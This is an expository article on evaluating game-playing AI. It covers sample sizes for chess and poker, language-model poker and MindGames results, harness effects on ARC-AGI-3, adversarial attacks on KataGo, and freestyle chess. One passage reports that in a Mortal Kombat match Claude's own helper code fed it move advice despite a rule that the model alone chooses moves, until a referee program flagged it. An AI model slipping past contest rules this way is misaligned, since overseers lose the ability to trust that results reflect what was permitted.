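By this standard, 40 games between two models can reliably reveal a gap of about 150 points, but not one of 50. A league can detect smaller gaps because it also uses each model's results against everyone else. Game Arena's combined ranking of November 2026 drew on 147,015 matches among 39 models in ten games. If these had all been two-player matches, spread evenly, then in each game each pair would have met about 20 times, but each model would have played about 750 matches. Short knockouts don't have this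 advantage. Stockfish won the TCEC Cup final of April 2020 against Leela with one win and three draws.

Poker needs far larger samples because the cards affect the result of a hand much more than most differences in skill do. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, put the winnings of strong professionals at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands, or 0.05 per hand. Their own program, GTO Wizard AI, had beaten Slumbot, winner of the 2018 Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. After 150,000 hands, the uncertainty was still ±4.1. If that figure is one standard error, the standard deviation of a single hand is about 16 big blinds, and the same formula gives

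n = (2.8 × 16 / 0.05)² ≈ 800,000 hands

That is more than 2,000 times the number of chess games needed for a 50-point gap.

One common way to reduce the luck is to deal the same cards twice, swapping the players' seats the second time, much as TCEC plays each opening from both sides. Softmax does this in its online poker league for AI programs. The other common method is to estimate the luck and subtract it. If a player receives a hand worth 8 big blinds more than average, 8 is subtracted from their result, however the hand turns out. These corrections average zero over all possible deals, so they don't favour either player. Provost and colleagues use AIVAT, a refined version of this method that needs only a tenth as many hands.

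Popular poker contests rarely use enough hands or correct for luck. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* describes a five-day event that o3 won against eight other chatbots. Each chatbot started with $100,000 and played 3,799 hands. According to FeedBagel's *AI Poker Tournament Results*, o3 finished with $136,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $133,641 and Grok with $128,796. Assuming a $20 big blind and a typical standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand, chance alone would move each total by about $12,000. o3's profit was probably not just luck, but luck could easily have decided the order of the top three.

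### Poker and Werewolf

Game Arena added poker and Werewolf in February 2026 to test play with hidden information. In Werewolf, a team of villagers has to identify the players who are secretly werewolves, using only conversation and votes. Kelly points out that a model must do well in both roles, so its ranking depends on how well it deceives as well as how well it detects deception. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both Werewolf and chess at the launch.

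The poker event began with a knockout in which the top eight models played two at a time. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* describes 20,000 hands among 17 models at ten-seat tables, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rated highest. A player at a ten-seat table can win most of its money from the weakest opponents without being the best in a direct match, so ten-seat and two-player rankings may differ no matter how many hands are played.

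Provost and colleagues avoided depending on the mix of entrants by giving every model the same opponent. In March 2026 they had 14 language models each play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, which plays close to an equilibrium. The models saw a text record of the hand and had no calculators or other tools. The results, corrected for luck, include:

| Player | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
| --- | --- |
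| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| A program that always folds | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| A program that acts at random | −284.9 ± 30.0 |

GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. The best models of early 2026 lost about a quarter as much as a program that always folds, although the top three are too close to rank. Provost and colleagues stress that all the models remained far below their program, but the best general-purpose models did about as well against it as Slumbot, a former champion engine that had lost to it by 19.4. These models might still lose to Slumbot, because results against a common opponent don't show who would win a direct match.

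Some mistakes had little to do with strategy. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as if they matched. The error usually happened at the start of the hand and affected the model's decisions for the rest of it.

### MindGames and the cost of other players' errors

The largest contest of language-model agents with detailed public records took place at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *MINDGAMES* (MindGames organisers and teams, 2026) covers 944 agents from 76 teams and 29,571 games. The entries ranged from specially trained small models to large ones with added memory and the ability to run code. They played Colonel Blotto, a three-player prisoner's dilemma with a round of messages before each decision, the team word game Codenames, and Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf.

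The organisers first let teams improve their agents on an open ladder. They then froze the entries, reset the ratings and held a final stage of 4,264 games. An agent had to play at least 50 games of Secret Mafia and 30 of each other game to receive a final ranking. Thirty games is very few for telling similar agents apart. The organisers also found a more serious problem with what the rankings measured.

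Agents often broke the rules, and when one player forfeits, others can win without playing well. This matters more as the number of players grows. If each player independently fails in 10% of games, at least one fails in 19% of two-player games and 47% of six-player games. In Secret Mafia, a small group of models made unusually many errors, and an agent could climb the ranking by staying in the game while others dropped out. The organisers consider the rankings in Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma fairly trustworthy. They found that Codenames rewarded following the rules as well as giving good clues, and that the Secret Mafia results were the least reliable guide to strategic skill.

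Better agents could win more often in Secret Mafia for either reason, so playing more games would not fix the ranking. The organisers instead chose a fixed set of highly ranked agents that caused few errors, so that developers can test new agents against them. The organisers also report errors separately from results.

### What the harness adds or takes away

The rule for illegal moves can greatly affect a chess result. Suppose a model makes an illegal move in 5% of its attempts and needs 40 moves to finish a game. Game Arena declares the game lost only after four failures on the same turn, which would almost never happen if the errors were independent. The website chessbenchllm allows one retry, then declares a forfeit after a second illegal move. If both errors must occur on the same turn, the model forfeits about 10% of its games. If they can occur anywhere in the game, as under the international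 rules for human players, it forfeits about 60%. These figures are only illustrative because real errors aren't independent, and a model that has lost track of the board may well repeat its mistake.

Memory can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar single-player puzzle games whose rules and goals a model must discover for itself. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to the ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2% with the adapted harness and 54.9% with the standard one. Comparing Sol's score on the adapted harness with Astra's on the standard one would wrongly suggest that Sol is the stronger model.

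OpenAI had identified the cause that summer, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored surprisingly badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its earlier moves and brief notes. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of discarding them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

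ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, now reports both kinds of result. Its September 2026 report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same interface, and the adapted harness to measure what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. The adapted harness is closer to how people use these models. The standard harness isn't completely neutral either, because it deletes a model's earlier reasoning, and a model trained to rely on that reasoning loses more. GPT-6 Astra's standard score varied from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it was allowed, while its adapted score never fell below 96.7%.

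If a chess harness supplies the full position every turn, better memory probably helps less, since the model has already learned the rules. It could help a lot in a long negotiation or a game of Werewolf, where the model has to keep track of who said what.

### Did the model or its code choose the move?

Some harnesses help the player decide as well as remember. In December 2026, the YouTube channel Bears Gaming Den staged a match in the fighting game Mortal Kombat II between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Freedom Bunker's full account, the game paused every 12 frames and sent both models the same screenshot, along with each fighter's health and position. Each model had up to 20 seconds to choose its button presses for the next 12 frames. The game resumed only after both had answered, so thinking faster gave no advantage.

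Each model had also written its own program to read the game and press the buttons. Under the rules, this code could report facts and carry out a chosen move, but "the model alone chooses the moves". A few minutes into the final, a referee program that GPT had built flagged a line in Claude's code. Whenever Claude's character pulled the opponent in with a spear, the code told the model to walk forward for three frames and throw an uppercut. Claude had measured this combination in practice at 40 points of damage. Claude's own referee program agreed. The channel's owner discarded the unfinished game, had the advice replaced with statements of fact, and restarted the final.

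Claude then won 6–0 in games and 12–4 in rounds, with the players swapping characters halfway through. The ruling made the contest fairer but didn't fully separate the model from its code. Claude's program still reported when the spear had hit and when the opponent was dizzy, while GPT's had never supplied such messages. Claude had also spent about twice as long preparing, and had found that one of its uppercuts never worked because the game required seven frames of crouching first. The match therefore compared whole systems, including the programs the models had written and the practice they had done. The 6–0 score is fairly strong evidence that Claude's system was better, since an equally matched one would win all six games only once in 64 matches. It doesn't show that Claude is better at games in general. A month earlier, teams of GPT-6.1 Sol agents had beaten teams of Claude Opus 5.5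 agents by six rounds to three in a Minecraft contest.

Poker offers a clearer comparison because someone has measured the added code alone. Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Texas Hold'em on GTOWizard HUNL* lists results from May 2026 for a rule-based module called PokerSkill. The figures appear to be losses to GTO Wizard AI in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Language model | Alone | With PokerSkill |
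| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 132 |
| GPT-5.5 | 132 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 | 87 |

GPT-5.5 and the module each lost 132 on their own but only 57 together, so both evidently contributed to the improvement. The small difference between the two Claude models with PokerSkill is probably noise.

### Opponents who never entered

GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so its matches reveal only some of their weaknesses. Provost and colleagues distinguish between choosing an action that loses money even against an equilibrium opponent and choosing good actions in the wrong proportions. Their benchmark detects only the first kind of mistake, just as an equilibrium player at rock-paper-scissors gains nothing against someone who always plays rock.

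The language models appear to make the second kind of mistake often. Before the shared cards appeared, GPT-5.3 usually re-raised only with the very best hands and called with almost everything else. An observant opponent could fold whenever it re-raised and lose very little. Provost and colleagues expect that such an opponent could win far more from these models than their own program did, but they haven't measured how much.

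Softmax includes two tiny poker games in its league for this reason, one with three cards and the other with six. These games are small enough that the exact best response to any policy is easy to compute, so each program gets an exploitability score alongside its results. Nobody can compute an exact best response for full poker or chess. The fixed set of agents from MindGames makes new results easier to compare over time, but it can't replace an exploitability score, because a developer can tune an agent to beat those opponents without making it stronger against others.

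## Attack experiments against superhuman Go programs

In an attack experiment, researchers train a new opponent solely to beat one program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to play well above the level of the best humans, although a novice could beat the attacker.

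### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo, so it could not learn from its defeats. The attacker, which they call the adversary, began as a small, randomly initialised network and learned by a version of AlphaZero's loop with two main changes. First, it played all its games against KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. Second, its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could find moves that work against KataGo even if a sensible opponent would punish them.

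An adversary that loses every game has little to learn from, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once it could beat the latest network, they gradually raised KataGo's search from none to 131,072 simulations per move.

The first adversary exploited KataGo's tendency to pass too early. Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search often passed while still behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against this version, and its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then repeated the training against the patched program, which produced a completely different attack that also worked on the unpatched one.

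### How KataGo loses a ring of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points beside the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

The second adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring, so the small group looks lost. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the ring can't be saved. It then loses so many stones at once that it loses the game.

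A Go expert on the team analysed one such game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began the small group at move 20 and the outer encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189. The expert thought that even someone with a few months' experience might have found the saving move. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

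David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network evaluates a group by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, the information returns to its starting point, so the network may count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found that changing a single stone to break the ring could greatly alter KataGo's evaluation, even when the change barely affected the position. This is good evidence that the ring shape causes the error, though it doesn't prove that the network counts liberties more than once.

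### Search, training cost and strength at ordinary Go

The adversary won less often when KataGo searched more, but it still won most games. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million simulations can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million simulations and gave it a billion to find a winning move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

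Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip), which Wang and colleagues estimate is 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A version saved about halfway through training won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

The adversary is very poor at ordinary Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is also novice level. The results are non-transitive, since a novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice. The adversary's wins reveal something unusual about KataGo because they don't come from greater overall skill at Go. The adversary was at a slight disadvantage against people because its search modelled them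 as playing like KataGo, but the researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped much.

### Attacks on other programs, and wins by people

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the adversary's method by studying its games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on the KGS Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine handicap stones, a lead big enough that a human professional could expect to beat anybody. The same method beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they ran 100,000 simulations per move. Other people have since repeated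 the attack against several programs, including FineArt, made by the Chinese company Tencent.

In these games, a person used one AI's discovery to beat another AI. Pelrine's wins show that the method is simple enough for a person to understand and adapt during a game. They don't suggest that experts are better than KataGo at Go in general, or that people would have found the method unaided. Many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

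### Objections to the attack

One objection is that the adversary had an unfair advantage because it could run KataGo's network on any position. Wang and colleagues reply that anyone who can download or buy a program can do the same, and that the adversary never saw the network's internal weights. They also point to the adversary's wins against other programs, but its low scores there suggest that its own play depends heavily on access to the victim's network. Pelrine's wins are a better answer, since Pelrine didn't consult the victim's network during the games, but discovering the method took about a million training games with access to KataGo.

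A second objection, about the scoring rules, applies only to the early passing attack. Human players normally agree at the end which stones are doomed and remove them before counting. The experiment used computer rules that count most such stones as they stand, so KataGo sometimes lost by passing in positions that people would have scored as wins for it. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these rules and that they had switched off its options for human-style scoring. Passing was therefore a real error by KataGo, though it would matter little in a human game. The ring attack avoids this objection because it captures KataGo's stones during play.

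Rings are also very rare in normal play, as Wang and colleagues accept, but their adversary can produce one in almost every game, and so can a person who knows how. The rarity is a good reason to keep trusting KataGo's analysis of ordinary games, but it offers little protection against an opponent who is trying to create a ring.

### Three defences and the attacks that followed

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post about the attack, asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could fix, or whether a new adversary would always find another bug. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) investigated this question in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries against three kinds of defence.

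**Training on ring positions.** In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 simulations. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new network, it won 47% at 4,096 simulations. Tseng and colleagues later found another ring attack and a "gift attack" that didn't need a ring. In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Wu added examples of both attacks to the training. By May 2024 their win rates had fallen from 65% to 3% and from 91% to zero, but a new adversary using a larger ring won 75% of its games.

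**Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 simulations, but the ninth adversary still found a new form of the ring attack.

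KataGo and the other programs that lost to the attack probably all use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It won two of three games against professionals but also lost to ring attacks.

| Program under attack | New attack | Adversary's wins | Wins when the program searched more | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the program's |
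| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Ring | 97% at 4,096 simulations | 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | Falls sharply above 1,024 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
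| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by an adversary from outside the nine rounds | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer program | Ring | – | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

(The first row gives 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimate a higher training cost for KataGo.)

The last column includes the training of any earlier adversary that the new one was built on. The figure for the transformer program is 467% because the program had a short training run and its adversary started from the original KataGo adversary. Training that adversary further took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the program itself.

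Search helped much more against some attacks than others. The December 2023 network needs only about 64 simulations to play at a superhuman level, so even the 512 in the table is a strong setting. The adversaries always used 600 simulations, so some may have won at 512 simply because they searched more. Tseng and colleagues tested this on the three adversaries whose wins depended most on the network using few simulations. When these adversaries played without search, they still won 13% to 29% of their games.

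The defences made attacks less reliable, but their effect on the amount of computing an attack needs is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that winning 90% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 simulations would take about 10,000 GPU-days. The 2024 adversary won 75% of games against a network with nearly five times as much defensive training, after only 293 GPU-days of training beyond the adversary it started from. Adversaries often improve suddenly during training, so extrapolating from early results is unreliable.

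Pelrine also carried out several of the new attacks by hand. One took more than 20 attempts against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations. The attack with the larger ring worked on the third attempt at 4,096 simulations, and the attack on the transformer was the easiest. Pelrine managed the gift attack only when KataGo didn't search.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In a test based on 24 games by the original adversary, the attack succeeded 24% of the time against this network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional one. Tseng and colleagues' transformer did even better against the original adversary, losing only 2.5% of its games at 512 simulations, but it lost 78% at 65,536 simulations to an adversary trained against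 it. The hybrid network would also need to be tested against an adversary trained to beat it before anyone could say that it removes the vulnerability.

### Why self-play leaves these positions untested

To set up the ring attack during self-play, one copy of the network would have to let the other surround one of its groups and take much of the board. The network rates those moves as losing, so neither copy plays them often, and the positions that follow rarely appear in training.

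Even if a ring appears by chance, self-play may not correct the mistake. Both copies of the network rate the ring as safe, so its owner doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't attack it. The ring survives to the end of the game, which seems to confirm the rating. An outside adversary can break this pattern because it doesn't rate attacking the ring as pointless.

KataGo can beat every opponent it normally meets and still be highly exploitable. The convergence theorems for self-play don't rule this out, because they don't cover networks trained the way KataGo's was.

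Wu's defence is fairly direct evidence for this explanation, since one game in 1,250 was enough to stop the original adversary. KataGo's history with the Flying Dagger, a difficult opening, also supports it. Early versions misplayed the opening until Wu added positions from it to the training. Tseng and colleagues left those positions out when they trained their transformer, and its one loss to a professional came after it misplayed the opening.

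Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play probably causes the ring weakness, because changing the type of network didn't remove it. But Ju and colleagues trained Go networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and the convolutional network was still highly vulnerable. Rings are rare in human games too, so the more general cause seems to be a shortage of ring positions in the training data. Self-play is one way this shortage can arise.

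However, missing positions can't be the whole explanation. After nine rounds of training against ring attacks, KataGo still lost to a slightly different one. A person who understands one of these attacks can defend against nearly all of them, but the network apparently learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

Tseng and colleagues propose training against a much larger variety of attacks, or using population methods such as PSRO that might discover attacks on their own. AlphaStar's league already included exploiters, which played much the same role as Wang and colleagues' adversary. The difficulty is the computation needed to train the adversaries, which took 5,114 GPU-days over the nine rounds, about 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

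## Tournament records: people playing with chess engines

Kellin Pelrine beat superhuman Go programs without computer help during the game. In advanced chess, players may consult an engine before every move. Freestyle chess permits any assistance, including several computers and other people. The results go back to 1998, but they come from competitions, not controlled experiments. Entrants brought their own hardware, opening preparation and helpers, so a team's win over an unattended engine was not necessarily due to the human player.

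### León and the first freestyle tournament

Garry Kasparov proposed advanced chess after losing to Deep Blue, and played the first match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Ozymandias (2019), a pseudonymous freestyle player who wrote a history of the format, recalls that each player had a 333 MHz Pentium II computer and could use an engine or a database of past games, but not both. The match ended 3–3, according to *The Rise and Fall*, an online history of the format. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. Kasparov said the engine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Six games are too few to confirm this, but later data from many more players are consistent with his explanation.

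The León events continued until 2002 and were open only to elite grandmasters. Amateurs got their chance in 2005, when the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi began sponsoring freestyle tournaments on ChessBase's online server. By 2008 it had sponsored eight of these PAL/CSS tournaments, with total prizes of $132,000.

An amateur team called ZackS won the first freestyle chess tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identifies its members as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen of New Hampshire, whose US ratings were 1685 and 1398. They used three ordinary computers and four engines (Fritz, Shredder, Junior and Chess Tiger). In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had the help of computers and a colleague rated above 2600. Two Hydra machines, which had 16 and 32 processors and special chess hardware, had already been eliminated. Some spectators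 suspected that a top grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov, was secretly helping the amateurs. Kasparov denied it and pointed out that the rules would have allowed such help.

Kasparov later wrote that, at this event, a weak human with a machine and a better process had proved superior to a strong computer alone and also to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. He used "process" to mean the amateurs' skill at directing their computers to look deeply into the right positions.

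ZackS won the final by 2.5–1.5. If two teams are equally strong and draw half their games, each has a 36% chance of winning a four-game match by at least that margin. ZackS also got through a qualifier, the main event and the earlier knockout rounds, which adds some evidence that ZackS was strong, but dozens of teams entered and one of them had to win. Four days before the result, with three grandmasters and ZackS still in the competition, ChessBase had tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

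The result is much better evidence that the engines had made personal chess skill nearly irrelevant than that the amateurs had a better process. Some of the grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points higher than the two amateurs. Without computers, the weaker side would be expected to score about one point in 317 games. But nobody recorded how each team worked or tested the same people and computers with a different procedure. ZackS may also have had a good tournament by chance. In the qualifying stage of June 2007, an entry under the same name scored four points out of eight and came 54th of 112.

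### An unattended machine comes first

That 2007 stage is also the best-known early success for an engine playing alone. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reports that the engine Rybka won it, running on 32 processors under the name Mission Control. Rybka won five games, drew three and lost none. Its operator, Sujay Jagannathan, did not choose its moves.

About half of the entrants let an engine play automatically, and five of the ten qualifiers were unattended engines, as expected if human involvement made no difference on average. The comparison is rough because Mission Control had far more computing power than most of its opponents, and some people may have left their engines unattended only because they were busy. One of the other five qualifiers had a person choosing moves in only two of its eight games. None of the grandmasters who entered qualified.

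Results could vary widely, even for the same operator. Mission Control's operator had reached the previous final with similar hardware and finished second last, after two engine bugs in endgames and some lost connections. Results for human-engine teams varied just as much. Anson Williams, who played as Intagrand, came 83rd in June 2007, won the next PAL/CSS tournament later that year, and won the largest freestyle event of 2014.

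Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who promoted and later directed freestyle events, thought that longer games would give people a better chance to contribute. In 2014 he also argued that teams had done best in all-play-all events, where they could prepare for opponents they knew in advance. In open tournaments, players learned whom they would face only shortly before each round, and the teams' lead was smaller. If he is right, people contributed partly by preparing before the game.

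### The 2014 Freestyle Battle

The most detailed comparison between teams and unattended engines comes from the Freestyle Battle, which ran on the InfinityChess server from February to April 2014. Thirty invited entrants each played the other 29, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Before each round, they could decide whether to choose the moves themselves or leave an engine to play. Sixteen always played as teams, nine mostly did, three mostly used an unattended engine, and two always did. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted the results after 18 rounds, when teams and unattended engines had met 96 times:

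| Teams' games | Number | Wins, draws, losses | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 96 | 24, 59, 13 | 55.7% |
| With White | 54 | 20, 30, 4 | 64.8% |
| With Black | 42 | 4, 29, 9 | 44.0% |
| Against Stockfish | 48 | 14, 26, 8 | 56% |
| Against Cryptic, a private engine | 30 | 4, 22, 4 | 50% |
| Against Houdini 4 | 13 | 5, 8, 0 | 69% |
| Against Komodo | 5 | 1, 3, 1 | 50% |

The teams had 53.5 points and the engines 42.5. The Elo formula turns the teams' score into a lead:

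400 × log10(0.557 / 0.443) ≈ 40 points

Given this mix of wins, draws and losses, the standard error of the score is about 3.1 percentage points. The teams' score was 1.8 standard errors above an even result, just short of the usual threshold of two for statistical significance. The data are compatible with anything from no advantage to a lead of more than 80 rating points. Reliably detecting a 40-point lead would take about 220 games at this draw rate.

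The teams also had White more often, which is an advantage. Averaging their scores with White and with Black corrects for this and gives 54.4%, or about 31 Elo points, which is only 1.5 standard errors from an even score. Twenty of their 24 wins came with White, and Nickel concluded that teams gained mainly by exploiting an advantage from the opening. That is plausible, although the engines also won more often with White (nine wins) than with Black (four).

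Popular accounts often report this score as 53 wins for teams and 42 for engines, almost certainly by mistaking points for wins and dropping the half points. At that stage, teams had won 24 of the games and engines 13. The quoted numbers are also unlikely to describe the finished tournament. At the same rate of pairings, the last 11 rounds would have added about 59 games between teams and unattended engines. To bring the total to 95 wins, 58 of those games would have needed a winner, but more than 60% of the earlier games had been draws.

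The final standings don't show whether teams of people and engines were stronger than unattended engines. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) gives the winning team, Intagrand, 20.5 points from 29 games, a point ahead of Maximus, but its table doesn't list games against unattended engines separately. People chose the moves in about 83% of entries, so a team would have come first about five times in six even if teams and engines had been equally strong.

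Hardware differences make the small lead harder to interpret. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran Cryptic on machines with 16 or 20 cores per processor, while many participants had ordinary four-core computers. Cryptic scored exactly 50% against the teams, so the teams' whole lead came from games against the other engines. However, most participants analysed on two computers, and a team could run different engines on each. The tournament results therefore can't show whether a team outperformed its own best engine on the same hardware, which is what synergy requires.

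*Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* (Klein, 2014) reports that in August 2014 Stockfish, playing alone, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who had help from the older engine Rybka. The result doesn't show whether Nakamura improved on Rybka's play, because Rybka was weaker than Stockfish and he could have improved its play considerably and still lost.

### How people helped and how they got in the way

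Nickel offers several explanations for the 2014 results. People chose openings that led to promising middlegames and endgames. They compared analyses from several engines, which sometimes differed, and spent extra time on critical lines of play. They could also target an opposing engine's known weaknesses, or share the analysis among several helpers if they coordinated well.

One missed win shows how directing an engine can help. In a game between two teams, Erdogan Günes had to choose between a quiet rook move and a queen check, which several engines rated as about equal. He trusted these first evaluations, played the rook move, and reached an equal endgame. The check would have won, but only because of a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared about ten moves later. His opponent, William Fuller, had noticed the winning move because the engine Komodo was analyzing it. In a later test, Stockfish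 took three minutes to find the check, and Houdini took 80 minutes to start rating it higher. When the tester played the check and the next few obvious moves on the board, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute.

Preparation could be just as useful. Alvin Alcala, who finished second as Maximus, faced an unattended engine called Akhtar that had lost earlier in the event with the French Defence. Alcala steered the game into the same opening and a blocked pawn structure, which engines of the time handled badly. Akhtar repeated the earlier game until its 15th move, and Alcala won. Ang (2014) quotes the full game in *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* and names predictability as a weakness of engines. The attacks on KataGo similarly exploited a program that did not adapt, but Alcala, unlike KataGo's attacker, was also strong in ordinary games. An engine with a varied opening book would have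 been harder to prepare for.

Engines playing alone had advantages too. They played their opening moves instantly and gained 15 seconds for each one. They also kept analysing while their opponents were thinking, so they could often answer an expected move at once. People lost time operating their software and sometimes interrupted an analysis before it found the best move. Those who overruled an engine had to be right often enough to make up for the times they were wrong.

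Players also made clerical mistakes. Juan Molina, who played as Ozymandias, listed 15 games affected by mouse slips, wrongly entered moves, engine bugs, mistaken resignations and similar accidents. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, judged that the accident clearly changed the result in five of them. Fifteen is only about 3% of the tournament's 435 games, but it is equal to roughly a tenth of the games that somebody won. Molina calculated that without such games, the gap between the top two and the third-best performer would have been only 20 to 30 Elo points.

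Some of these accidents could have happened to an engine playing unattended, but a mouse slip can happen only when a person enters the moves. A fair measure of the team's performance has to include mouse slips, even if the analysis behind the intended move was perfect. Better software could prevent them without making the person any better at choosing moves.

Software could also take over some of the useful work that people had done in freestyle chess, such as choosing between engines. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a program that does this.

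### Comparing the moves themselves

A draw gives little information, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the quality of the moves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) covers 850 performances from the eight PAL/CSS tournaments and about as many from engines playing alone in 2005–2008. Each performance contained at least 100 moves. Stockfish 4 analysed every position to the same depth. Regan measured how often players chose Stockfish's top-ranked move and how much worse their moves were than Stockfish's on average.

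On the first measure, teams produced 8 of the best 10 performances, 42 of the best 50 and 85 of the best 100. They would have produced about half if both groups had played equally well. When performances were ranked by average error, teams produced slightly fewer than half of the best ones.

Match rate and average error can disagree because match rate ignores the size of a mistake. Suppose one player matches Stockfish on 70 moves out of 100, and each of the other 30 loses a tenth of a pawn. The average error is 0.03 pawns. Another player matches only 60 moves, but each miss loses a twentieth of a pawn, so the average error is lower, at 0.02. People also tend to prefer positions with fewer reasonable moves, even when they have an engine's help, and such positions make it easier to match Stockfish. Average error seems the more relevant measure of strength, because a different move of equal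 value isn't a mistake.

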